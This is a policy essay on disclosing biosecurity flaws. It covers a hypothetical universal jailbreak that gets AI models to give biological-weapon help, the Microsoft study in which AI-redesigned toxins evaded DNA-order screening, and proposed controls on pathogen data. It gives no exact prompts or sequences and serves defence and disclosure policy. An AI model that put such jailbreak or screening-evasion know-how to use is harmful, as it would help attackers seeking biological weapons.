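Suppose 10% of evaluations find a serious danger, and evaluators who find one always leave the example tasks out of their report. Suppose other evaluators also leave them out 20% of the time, for commercial or practical reasons. When a report has no example tasks, the chance that the evaluators found a serious danger is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. If evaluators left the tasks out only when they found a serious danger, the chance would be 100%.

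If evaluators leave out more when a result is dangerous, the omissions can reveal the danger. They can avoid this by deciding what to publish before they see the results and leaving out the same things every time, but then they also withhold harmless details about safe models. Some experts instead want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. But the more fully developers report reassuring results, the more strongly a sparse report suggests a dangerous one.

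One solution would be to publish the same outline for every model and give the full evidence, whatever the result, to the same outside reviewers. They could then state publicly whether they agreed with the developer's overall risk rating. Readers would still learn the rating, but a general warning about a model helps an attacker much less than knowing which subject or technique to try. The Forum lets evaluators withhold even the sub-field of biology for this reason.

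### Who should make the decision

If several people know about a flaw, any one of them can publish it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) describes this as a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one person can impose an outcome the rest of the community doesn't want. If five researchers find the same flaw, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

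Writing about software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, Millett, who works at the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, argues against publishing a flaw before there is a patch, and against setting a deadline that the people repairing it can't meet. He thinks a fixed deadline for publication may suit an ordinary software bug, but not a biological weakness that may never have a patch.

A formal review makes it less likely that one person's mistake decides what gets published. Atanda and colleagues designed such a process for RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. Along with the research proposal, the project leader fills in a short form describing any hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it and what good it could do. A longer form is due within eight weeks of the project's start or by its midpoint, whichever comes first. The team completes both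 forms again at the end of the project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards.

The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5. A five-by-five grid turns the average scores into one of four recommendations:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
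| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. The grid works badly for rare catastrophes, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge, because it puts a 0.01% chance in the same band as a 1% chance. For an event that would kill a million people, that is the difference between 100 expected deaths and 10,000. They advise estimating such risks directly and comparing them with other unlikely disasters.

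The process also relies on the project leader to notice the hazard, since a "no" to the opening question ends the first form. RAND's managers review that answer and decide whether to call in a board of experts, which only advises them. The team tried the questions on existing RAND projects, but the paper gives no figures on how reliably the process separates dangerous findings from safe ones.

Speakers at a 2025 workshop on computational biology doubted that researchers are good at noticing hazards. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records their individual views, not a consensus. Microbiologist Michael Imperiale said he hadn't known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined a US government advisory board on biosecurity. He thought the publication stage was "way too late" to stop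 a dangerous paper, partly because authors can try one journal after another.

The history of journal review partly supports him. In 2011 two teams submitted papers on modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The advisory board at first recommended withholding some of the details, but a World Health Organization panel favoured full publication, and the journals published the papers. The American Society for Microbiology then set up a committee to review risky papers. It has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. The committee may be too lenient, or changes may have been enough in every case.

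Reviewers can also be too cautious. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said the reviewers of a paper on flaws in DNA-order screening gave opinions that varied with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence if the authors keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless passage, and any of them can have it removed, the passage has a 41% chance of being cut.

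Requiring a majority would cut that chance to about 1%, but the majority could then overrule the one expert who had spotted a real danger. Requiring every objector to describe a specific harm would be better. Nick Sofroniew said that his company, EvolutionaryScale, had asked reviewers of its protein-design models to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and that the reviewers had agreed with one another fairly easily. Their agreement doesn't prove they were right, especially as the company had told them to set aside more speculative dangers.

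Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a more basic objection to tiers: "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." One of RAND's experts made the same point about information given to governments. This is a good reason to keep the trusted group small and to send each member only what they need. Tiers are still worth using because even if a secret leaks after a year, defenders will have had that year to prepare.

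Several workshop participants stressed that a decision to withhold can always be revisited, while publication is permanent. They are right about the information itself, but delay can also cause permanent harm, for instance by holding up a vaccine during an outbreak.

### Objections to secrecy

Secrecy can prevent other scientists from discovering that an alarming result is wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

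The other laboratories, however, found the error without first publishing the sequence. Sharing in confidence can allow replication, but only if it happens quickly and includes scientists with no stake in the original claim. For a jailbreak, an independent biologist should check whether the model's answers are accurate before anyone announces that it can help make a weapon.

Another objection is that secrecy lets developers make claims nobody can check. A company could exaggerate a danger to make its model seem powerful, or call a model safe without showing the evidence. During the GPT-2 dispute, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Few outsiders could afford to replicate a leading model today, and replicating one to test for biological dangers would create the very dangers being tested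 for.

The Forum's public tier partly answers this objection, since it includes the study's limitations and outlines its methods and findings. The summary would be more convincing if outsiders could also see the evidence behind it. The Forum's members are AI developers, and its reasons for keeping training data private include "proprietary concerns" as well as misuse. Companies should have to state separately which details they withhold for safety and which for commercial reasons.

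Restrictions also favour people with the right connections. Scientists developing an mpox vaccine could not at first use AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins, because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. They got access after several weeks, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). These were expert vaccine researchers, and a less prominent team might have waited longer or given up.

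This case concerns access to a tool, but a trusted network for dangerous findings could exclude people in the same way. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal would help. It would also help to have scientists from poorer institutions contribute to the rules, as Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* suggested at the workshop. Access would still be unequal, because the credentials of people at well-known institutions will always be easier to check.

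Scientists also get no reward for deciding not to publish, as participants at the National Academies workshop noted. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad proposed letting researchers register a risk analysis and receive academic credit for it. A coordinator's dated record of reports could similarly give credit to an outsider who finds a jailbreak.

### Sorting the invented case

The researcher's prompt worked on models from five companies. By 27 February 2027, when the researcher announced the flaw, company E still hadn't replied and B had blocked only the exact wording. The material can be sorted as follows:

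| Material | Decision | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a universal biological jailbreak exists | Publish | Everyone, on 27 February |
| Hours spent, the testers' expertise and the limits of the test | Publish | Everyone, after the repairs |
| Companies' names and the dates of their replies and repairs | Publish | Everyone, after the repairs |
| General type of technique | Share | Affected developers and trusted testers |
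| Biological subject and test questions | Share | The developers' biologists and relevant government agencies |
| Detailed assessment of how much the answers would help an attacker | Share | The same biologists and agencies |
| Exact prompt | Withhold | Affected developers only, with a review after 12 months |
| The models' answers | Withhold | Specialists who read them on the developers' own systems |

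The table departs from the Frontier Model Forum's tiers in one place. The Forum would tell only trusted networks that a model can be exploited, even if the report named neither the model nor the method. The table makes that fact public. AISI has already said publicly that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so attackers would learn little from hearing of one more, and customers could ask their suppliers about the problem.

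The researcher shouldn't name any of the affected companies while some remain exposed, even those that have repaired their models. If the announcement said that five companies were affected and named four, readers could guess the fifth from the short list of leading developers. If a company never responds, the researcher can eventually publish the dates without names and leave a government body to decide whether to identify it.

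The prompt comes up for review on 11 January 2028, a year after the first reports. By then the developers may have replaced the affected models, which would make publishing the prompt less risky. The researcher should still ask the developers whether close variants work on their current models, and keep the prompt private if any do or if a developer won't say.

The model's answers have no release date. They may contain only facts already in the scientific literature, but a model can gather scattered facts and put them in a useful order. One workshop participant gave the example of a study that explains how to get from A to B and another that explains how to get from B to C. Each may be safe to publish alone, but a document that connects them shows how to get from A to C.

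## How a flaw in DNA-order screening was found, fixed and published

In October 2023, two Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that companies that make DNA to order might no longer recognise them. The scientists told some of the companies in confidence, helped repair the screening software, and published the full study in *Science* two years later. They still restrict access to part of the evidence. Microsoft calls this the Paraphrase Project.

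### What DNA suppliers check

Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins. Biologists who design a protein on a computer usually order the matching DNA from a supplier. Some proteins are toxins or help viruses infect people, so suppliers try to catch orders for the DNA that encodes them before shipping. Ordering is a good point at which to check because a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

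*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents, and close matches go to further review. Suppliers also check who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

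Much of this screening is voluntary. More than 40 companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members compete for customers but develop screening practices together. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework to steer federal research money towards suppliers that screen, and by October 2025 it was rewriting the framework. According to the think tank IFP, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

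Suspicious orders seem to be rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and chairs the IGSC, said Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. That figure includes only orders that Twist's own checks caught.

Comparing DNA orders with known sequences works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. AI design tools make this check less reliable because they can propose proteins that differ from any found in nature but may have the same function as a natural one.

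### Who heard about the flaw first

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in autumn 2023. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening software would miss it. They chose ricin, a well-known poison, and worked entirely on computers.

DNA suppliers were among the first outsiders to hear of the flaw. Horvitz says in a Microsoft Research podcast that he approached Twist's chief executive, who put him in touch with Diggans. Thousands of redesigned versions of ricin passed the screening at Twist and at another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions. They went through "like a hot knife through butter", he says in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*.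 In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz gives the date of his and Wittmann's internal report as 27 October 2023.

The two scientists then showed the report to a few trusted people, including US officials. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's biosecurity lead according to The Tech, told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz also recalls that a biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In software, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and have had no time to prepare for.

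Microsoft responded by setting up a group modelled on the computer emergency response teams used in software security. Its members understood both the threat and the screening tools, and they kept the finding confidential while they worked on a fix.

### Ten months of confidential work

Wittmann says that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. But that fix dealt with ricin, and the group needed to know whether it would also work for other proteins. This wider effort took most of the ten months of confidential work that Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes.

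For the full study, the team chose 72 proteins: 62 toxins, mostly under export controls, and ten viral proteins. It used three open-source AI models to generate 76,080 redesigned sequences (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025) and ran them through four screening tools before and after the repair. The team made none of the redesigned proteins, so it estimated which ones might work using two computed scores, one for how realistic a sequence looked and one for how closely its predicted shape matched the original protein's.

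Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that, before the repair, the tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but couldn't reliably detect the redesigned ones. Results differed greatly between tools. Wittmann says that in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. After the repair, the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions judged more likely to work, according to the project's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024).

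The 3% that the tools missed isn't the chance that an attack would succeed. A missed version might not work, and the supplier would still check the customer. On the other hand, an average can conceal a weak tool. If three tools each caught 99% and the fourth caught 91%, the average would also be 97%, but a supplier that relied on the fourth would miss three times as many dangerous sequences as the average suggests. (These individual figures are invented.)

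In July 2024 the team told IGSC members about the flaw and the fix at the same time, and explained where to get the updated software. Diggans recalls that the members were grateful and relieved to receive a ready-made solution.

| Date | What happened | Who could know about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz wrote up the ricin study | Microsoft, a few suppliers and software makers, some workshop participants and US officials |
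| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | The group repaired the tools and tested them on more proteins | The same people and further partners |
| July 2024 | The team announced the flaw and the repair to the IGSC | More than 40 companies and organisations |
| December 2024 | The team posted a preprint without the most sensitive details | Everyone |
| October 2025 | *Science* published the paper | Everyone, with some data and code available only on request |

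A preprint made the flaw public after about 14 months, although people often describe the project as a two-year secret. That delay is still far longer than the 90 days customary for software. Suppliers in the IGSC had about five months to install the repair before the preprint appeared.

### Would the redesigned proteins work?

Outside scientists mostly praised the study, but some noted that nobody knew whether the redesigned proteins were dangerous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory work would be an important check, though treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but stressed that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment,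 time and money.

By June 2025, another team had found a way to do laboratory tests without making anything dangerous. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and measured whether the new versions still worked. Many had the right predicted shape, but that didn't guarantee that they worked. The team concluded that the AI tools of the time couldn't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening.

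This is the best evidence that the original flaw was less dangerous than the first results suggested. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans worked on both studies, but bias towards exaggeration is unlikely because the new finding makes their own discovery look less alarming. The remaining doubt is whether harmless proteins are a good guide to how toxins behave.

In a further computer study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the repaired software on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools performed well without any changes, and the other two did better after being upgraded. However, the study used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so it doesn't show whether the tools have got better at catching the sequences they missed in 2024.

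The authors also accept that the repair won't last. If future AI tools can design working proteins that have almost nothing in common with natural ones, comparing sequences will no longer help. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes software that would predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such software is ready for use yet.

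Critics have also faulted screening as a whole. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) argues that new rules and standards still concentrate on lists of known pathogens, although someone could in theory build something harmful that isn't based on any of them. Casadevall asked which vulnerabilities remain unknown. The project's members largely share these concerns. Wittmann wants several lines of defence rather than reliance on suppliers alone, and Diggans wants someone to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old by October 2025.

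### Arguing over what to publish

Deciding what to publish took much longer than the first repair. Wittmann says the team wrote a paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to two years working out what to include.

Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who, like Millett, works at the non-profit IBBIS, says some people thought the possible consequences were so catastrophic that nobody should ever share such information. Others thought nobody could build defences without it. Diggans, who complained that the most cautious reviewers had too much influence, told the National Academies workshop that part of the problem was a lack of ways to settle the argument, since researchers can't make the proteins in a laboratory to find out "if they're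 excellent weapons".

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team had withheld details to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. The journal's reviewers wanted to see some of those details.

The authors made progress by asking a narrower question about each piece of information, which was how much publishing it would help someone who could already download the same AI tools. They could publish anything that would hardly help such a person. As a result, the 2025 paper contains much that the 2024 preprint left out. Alexanian says that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, because it included data.

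The delay probably did little harm to security, because suppliers had the fix by July 2024. But it slowed other researchers who wanted to check the results or build better screening. Wittmann and Alexanian both hope the next team will be faster now that it has an example to follow.

### How IBBIS controls access

The authors gave the remaining sensitive material to IBBIS, which decides who may see it. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive the material.

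IBBIS holds three kinds of restricted material. The redesigned sequences are the least sensitive, because someone with the right skills could generate similar ones. The sequences together with the screening results would be more useful to an attacker. The team was most worried about the complete software, which would save an attacker the work of assembling it. These levels resemble the tiers the Frontier Model Forum recommends for biological results, but here a named organisation enforces the limits.

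Alexanian says the rules are meant to let most applicants in and to exclude people for specific reasons. A scientist without a recognised institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply if they think it made a mistake.

IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely, modelled on the one that funds Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

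IBBIS's NDAs are easier to defend than the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties because signers agree to keep another team's data secret, while bounty participants have to keep quiet about their own discoveries. IBBIS's scheme also provides for declassification, which the bounties' announced terms don't.

One weakness is that IBBIS isn't fully independent of the study. Its technical lead, Alexanian, is a co-author, so a critic who wants to check the results has to apply to an organisation that helped produce them. The expert committee and the written reasons reduce this problem. A committee member with no connection to the authors could handle requests from their critics.

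Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published the number of requests, the share approved or the time each took, so it is hard to judge how well the scheme works in practice. Publishing an annual count of approvals and refusals would not reveal anything dangerous. IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other researchers in October 2025, and it now also holds the restricted data from the 2026 study. This shows that the authors still find the scheme useful, but it is little evidence of whether outsiders can get access.

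Few other researchers could pay for such an arrangement. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, told the National Academies workshop that controlled access costs a lot of money, which independent academics and small start-ups don't have. She wants governments to help fund it.

### A test that the FBI approved in advance

In October 2023, another team tested DNA suppliers, but by placing real orders. With the FBI's approval, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Esvelt (2024) reports in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of them shipped DNA, although the person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research. He told a US Senate committee about the result in July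 2024. The date of the test comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

Microsoft needed the authorities' approval less, because its scientists worked with simulated proteins and the suppliers agreed to run the sequences through their software. Esvelt's orders could easily have looked like preparation for an attack. Advance approval meant that the agency most likely to investigate already knew about the test.

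Esvelt testified that everything his team and the suppliers did was legal and that no law regulated DNA synthesis, so the FBI's approval didn't exempt anyone from a ban. The FBI also couldn't waive any claim a supplier might have for breach of contract, and Esvelt doesn't mention having the suppliers' permission.

Microsoft's test found a weakness in software, which a few specialists could repair quietly. Esvelt's test found that suppliers often failed to stop an order that should have worried them, however good their screening software was. A software patch could not fix that, so he made the result public and asked Congress for an independent board to decide which laboratories should have access to which dangerous sequences. According to Esvelt, the IGSC itself had asked Congress for regulation, partly because suppliers have nobody to tell them which researchers are legitimate.

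A similar arrangement could help people who test AI models for biological jailbreaks. A researcher could register a test plan with a government body such as CAISI, which would record the purpose, the dates and how the researcher would store the answers. That record would be strong evidence of good faith if a prosecutor ever questioned the work. The researcher would still need a technical safe harbour, though. Registration also wouldn't have helped in the invented case, because the researcher found the prompt before there was a test plan to register.

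### What the invented case lacks

The Paraphrase Project was easier because it involved only a handful of DNA suppliers, and the invented case has the same advantage, with only five AI developers to contact. The suppliers also already had an industry group that cooperated on screening, and its chair was a member of the project. AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, but an outsider has no way to start its warning process.

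The suppliers also had less reason to be defensive than an AI developer does when someone reports a jailbreak. Their screening had failed because other people's AI tools had improved, and Microsoft brought a test set and offered to help. A jailbreak is a failure of the developer's own product, and the developer may worry about lawsuits or, since the suspension of Claude Fable 5, about losing the right to sell it.

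The repair was also comparatively easy to measure. The project could run the same sequences through each tool before and after the update and count how many it caught. Such a count is less conclusive for a jailbreak fix, because new variants of the jailbreak can appear. DNA screening has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the AI tools that design proteins are improving too.

Microsoft's standing may have mattered most. Horvitz could reach a supplier's chief executive and White House officials, and his company could pay for a permanent custodian. Diggans told him, "I'm really glad Microsoft got here first." Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI suggests that an independent researcher with an equally serious finding might have spent the ten months that the Paraphrase Project took trying to get someone to read it.

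The researcher in the invented case could still ask IBBIS for advice on what to hold back. Alexanian has invited people with similar problems to get in touch, and she wants to build a route for AI developers to warn the people who need to respond before a paper comes out. But IBBIS specialises in DNA synthesis, so it could probably help more with the biological answers than with the prompt.

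## Pathogen data in public databases and how it limits reporting

DNA screening happens when someone orders a sequence. Some biosecurity researchers want to intervene earlier, by restricting the data that AI models use to learn about dangerous viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for data that laboratories have yet to produce. No government appears to have adopted them. If one did, testers would have more trouble proving some flaws and publishing some of their proofs. When a dangerous dataset is already public, whoever finds it has no single owner to warn and no way to get every copy back.

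### What a model loses when developers leave data out

A biological AI model learns from biological data much as a chatbot learns from text. A protein language model, for example, trains on millions of proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. The patterns it learns help it predict whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Its predictions tend to be poor for kinds of protein that were rare in its training data.

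Some developers have used this to make their models safer. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 then did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

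The Evo 2 result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how well the model would have done with the missing viruses included. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for an older protein model, ESM-2. They trained it at five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and checked its predictions about mutations against laboratory measurements. Their score compares the predicted and measured rankings on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical).

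On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest when trained on the full data, but only 0.071 higher when trained without the viral data. On other proteins, the gain was almost the same with or without the viral data. Leaving data out can therefore weaken a model selectively, and the effect grows with model size.

However, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss. On the mutation test, it was the only family for which the team could be confident that the largest model had lost any ability. The scores measure skill at prediction, and nobody has worked out how they relate to the risk of harm. Later training can restore almost all of the lost performance, so the precaution is much less useful while the missing data remains freely available.

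Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the proposal, said the concern was specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). That distinction has become less clear. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave chatbots the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison. The test doesn't show that Anthropic used viral data, but it suggests that a company receiving jailbreak reports may also be training its models on the public sequence databases.

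### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Around the meeting's 50th anniversary in 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data to prevent the misuse of AI. Bloomfield and colleagues present the five levels of the new framework as their own attempt to design those controls, although Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself. Bloomfield and some of the same colleagues also made the case for controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

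Each Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) covers data that could help an AI model learn something more dangerous than it could from data at the level below. The name is modelled on the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | Category of data | Condition for access | Examples of security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
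| BDL-1 | General features of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity | The same, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for a particular use | The same, plus a secure research environment and decoy records |
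| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to humans than their natural forms | Screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and detailed records of the data's origin |

A watermark is a hidden identifier that helps officials trace leaked data to its source. A decoy is a fake record that legitimate users are unlikely to need, so opening it sets off an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several of these tools are immature. Watermarks may not survive editing, decoys could end up in genuine research, and there may be no lasting way to hide sensitive data from the people analysing it.

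For the two highest levels, the main protection would be a secure research environment. Researchers would send their code to the data, run it on isolated computers and take away only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study patients' health records this way. A biological version would also screen results for dangerous sequences and instructions, and would stop researchers from exporting models trained on the most hazardous data. Existing environments weren't built to train large AI models, so the computing would be expensive. Under the proposal, Congress would fund a shared platform that small laboratories could afford.

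### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would specify the viral families, kinds of data and quantities that each of the five levels covers. Before collecting data, a project's lead scientist would classify it, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification, and the Board would review the most worrying experiments itself.

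The rules would bind companies and privately funded scientists as well as recipients of government grants. They would also guarantee a deadline for decisions about classification and access, and an appeal to a neutral body. The proposal draws on the experience of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are difficult or impossible to appeal.

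The paper doesn't set a number of days. A deadline would also need a rule for what happens when a committee misses it. An overworked committee could release dangerous data by accident if silence counted as approval, but the deadline would achieve little if silence counted as refusal. Sending late cases automatically to the appeal body would avoid both problems.

### Doubts about the levels

The paper describes its levels as hypotheses that need testing. It assumes that a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because a genome alone reveals too little about how a virus behaves in a living body. But it acknowledges that several models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models can learn dangerous abilities from large numbers of sequences, most of which would fall into the lower levels,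 the scheme would restrict the wrong data.

Maiwald and colleagues' results partly support the proposal. When they removed some viral families from the training data, their models got worse mainly on those families and could not compensate with data from the others. Controls on a narrow set of data could therefore have a narrow effect, as Bloomfield and colleagues intend. But the study covered one model design, and ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses. A model that can look up related sequences while it runs might depend less on its training data.

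An open-science objection to the levels is that they could delay data sharing early in a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia that otherwise praises the proposal, asks how the rules would have worked at the start of COVID-19. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on pathogens that cause a significant and ongoing outbreak, but nobody knows at first how significant an outbreak will be. Scientists published the new coronavirus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. An exemption that depended on the declaration would have come 19 days after the genome was published.

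The genome would probably have fallen under BDL-1, so vaccine designers could have obtained it through managed access. Many scientists got coronavirus genomes that way from GISAID, a database whose users must identify themselves and agree not to pass the data on. Measurements of how the virus attached to human cells would have faced much stricter controls. It would be safer to let a public health agency lift the restrictions as soon as it suspects an outbreak, and to restore them if the suspicion proves wrong, although people would still have any data they had downloaded.

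### What governments have done since

US officials have acted mainly on laboratory experiments and DNA orders. A policy adopted in July 2026 bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments on pathogens (United States Government, 2026). It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a listed foreign institution. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security. That duty could cover some pathogen data, but the policy has no equivalent of the five levels to help institutions decide which.

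In November the White House told recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers of biological design tools. It also describes a Senate bill, S. 4069, that would have the standards agency NIST help prepare certain biological datasets for AI models. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The briefing doesn't mention the Biosecurity Data Levels.

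Policy researchers continue to propose related ideas. In August 2026 the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommended a federal office for biological data, stricter access to high-risk datasets and more openness from AI developers about their biological training data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants one tiered framework to replace federal agencies' incompatible data agreements, partly so that researchers can combine the data more easily. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH could write the first rules if Congress is slow. NIH proposed a new policy in August 2026, but its *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the policy as a modernisation of biosafety practices.

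### Proving a flaw without seeing the data

Suppose a developer announces that its biological model can no longer predict a dangerous viral trait, and a tester doubts it. The tester can collect the model's predictions but needs laboratory measurements to show that they are accurate. Under the proposal, new measurements of that kind could fall into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

The researcher in the hypothetical case would have less trouble, since each company can see from its own logs that its safeguards failed. Restricted data would matter only if a company accepted that the jailbreak worked but denied that the biological answers were accurate.

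Vetted access would let the tester make the comparison inside a secure research environment. Those environments block incoming internet connections, so the tester would have to bring in predictions collected beforehand, or the developer would have to install a copy of the model. Approval might take months, and a tester without an institution might never get it. Professional standing is also an imperfect guide to who will follow the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people it described as working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, without asserting that they meant harm.

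The database's custodian could instead keep the measurements and do the comparison. The tester would submit the model's predictions and receive only a score. This exposes much less data, but someone building a dangerous model could use repeated scores to improve it. The custodian should therefore check who is submitting predictions, limit the number of submissions, and send the result to the tester and the tested model's developer at the same time.

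A simpler test would use harmless viruses as stand-ins, much as Ikonomova and colleagues used harmless proteins to study DNA screening. If the developer had left those viruses out of the training data too, and the model still predicted their traits well, the tester would have reason to doubt the developer's claim. The evidence would be indirect, though, because the effect of leaving data out varied greatly between viral families in Maiwald and colleagues' tests. A tester could sensibly start with stand-ins, then ask a custodian for a score if the developer disputes the result. The tester should rarely need to see the restricted data.

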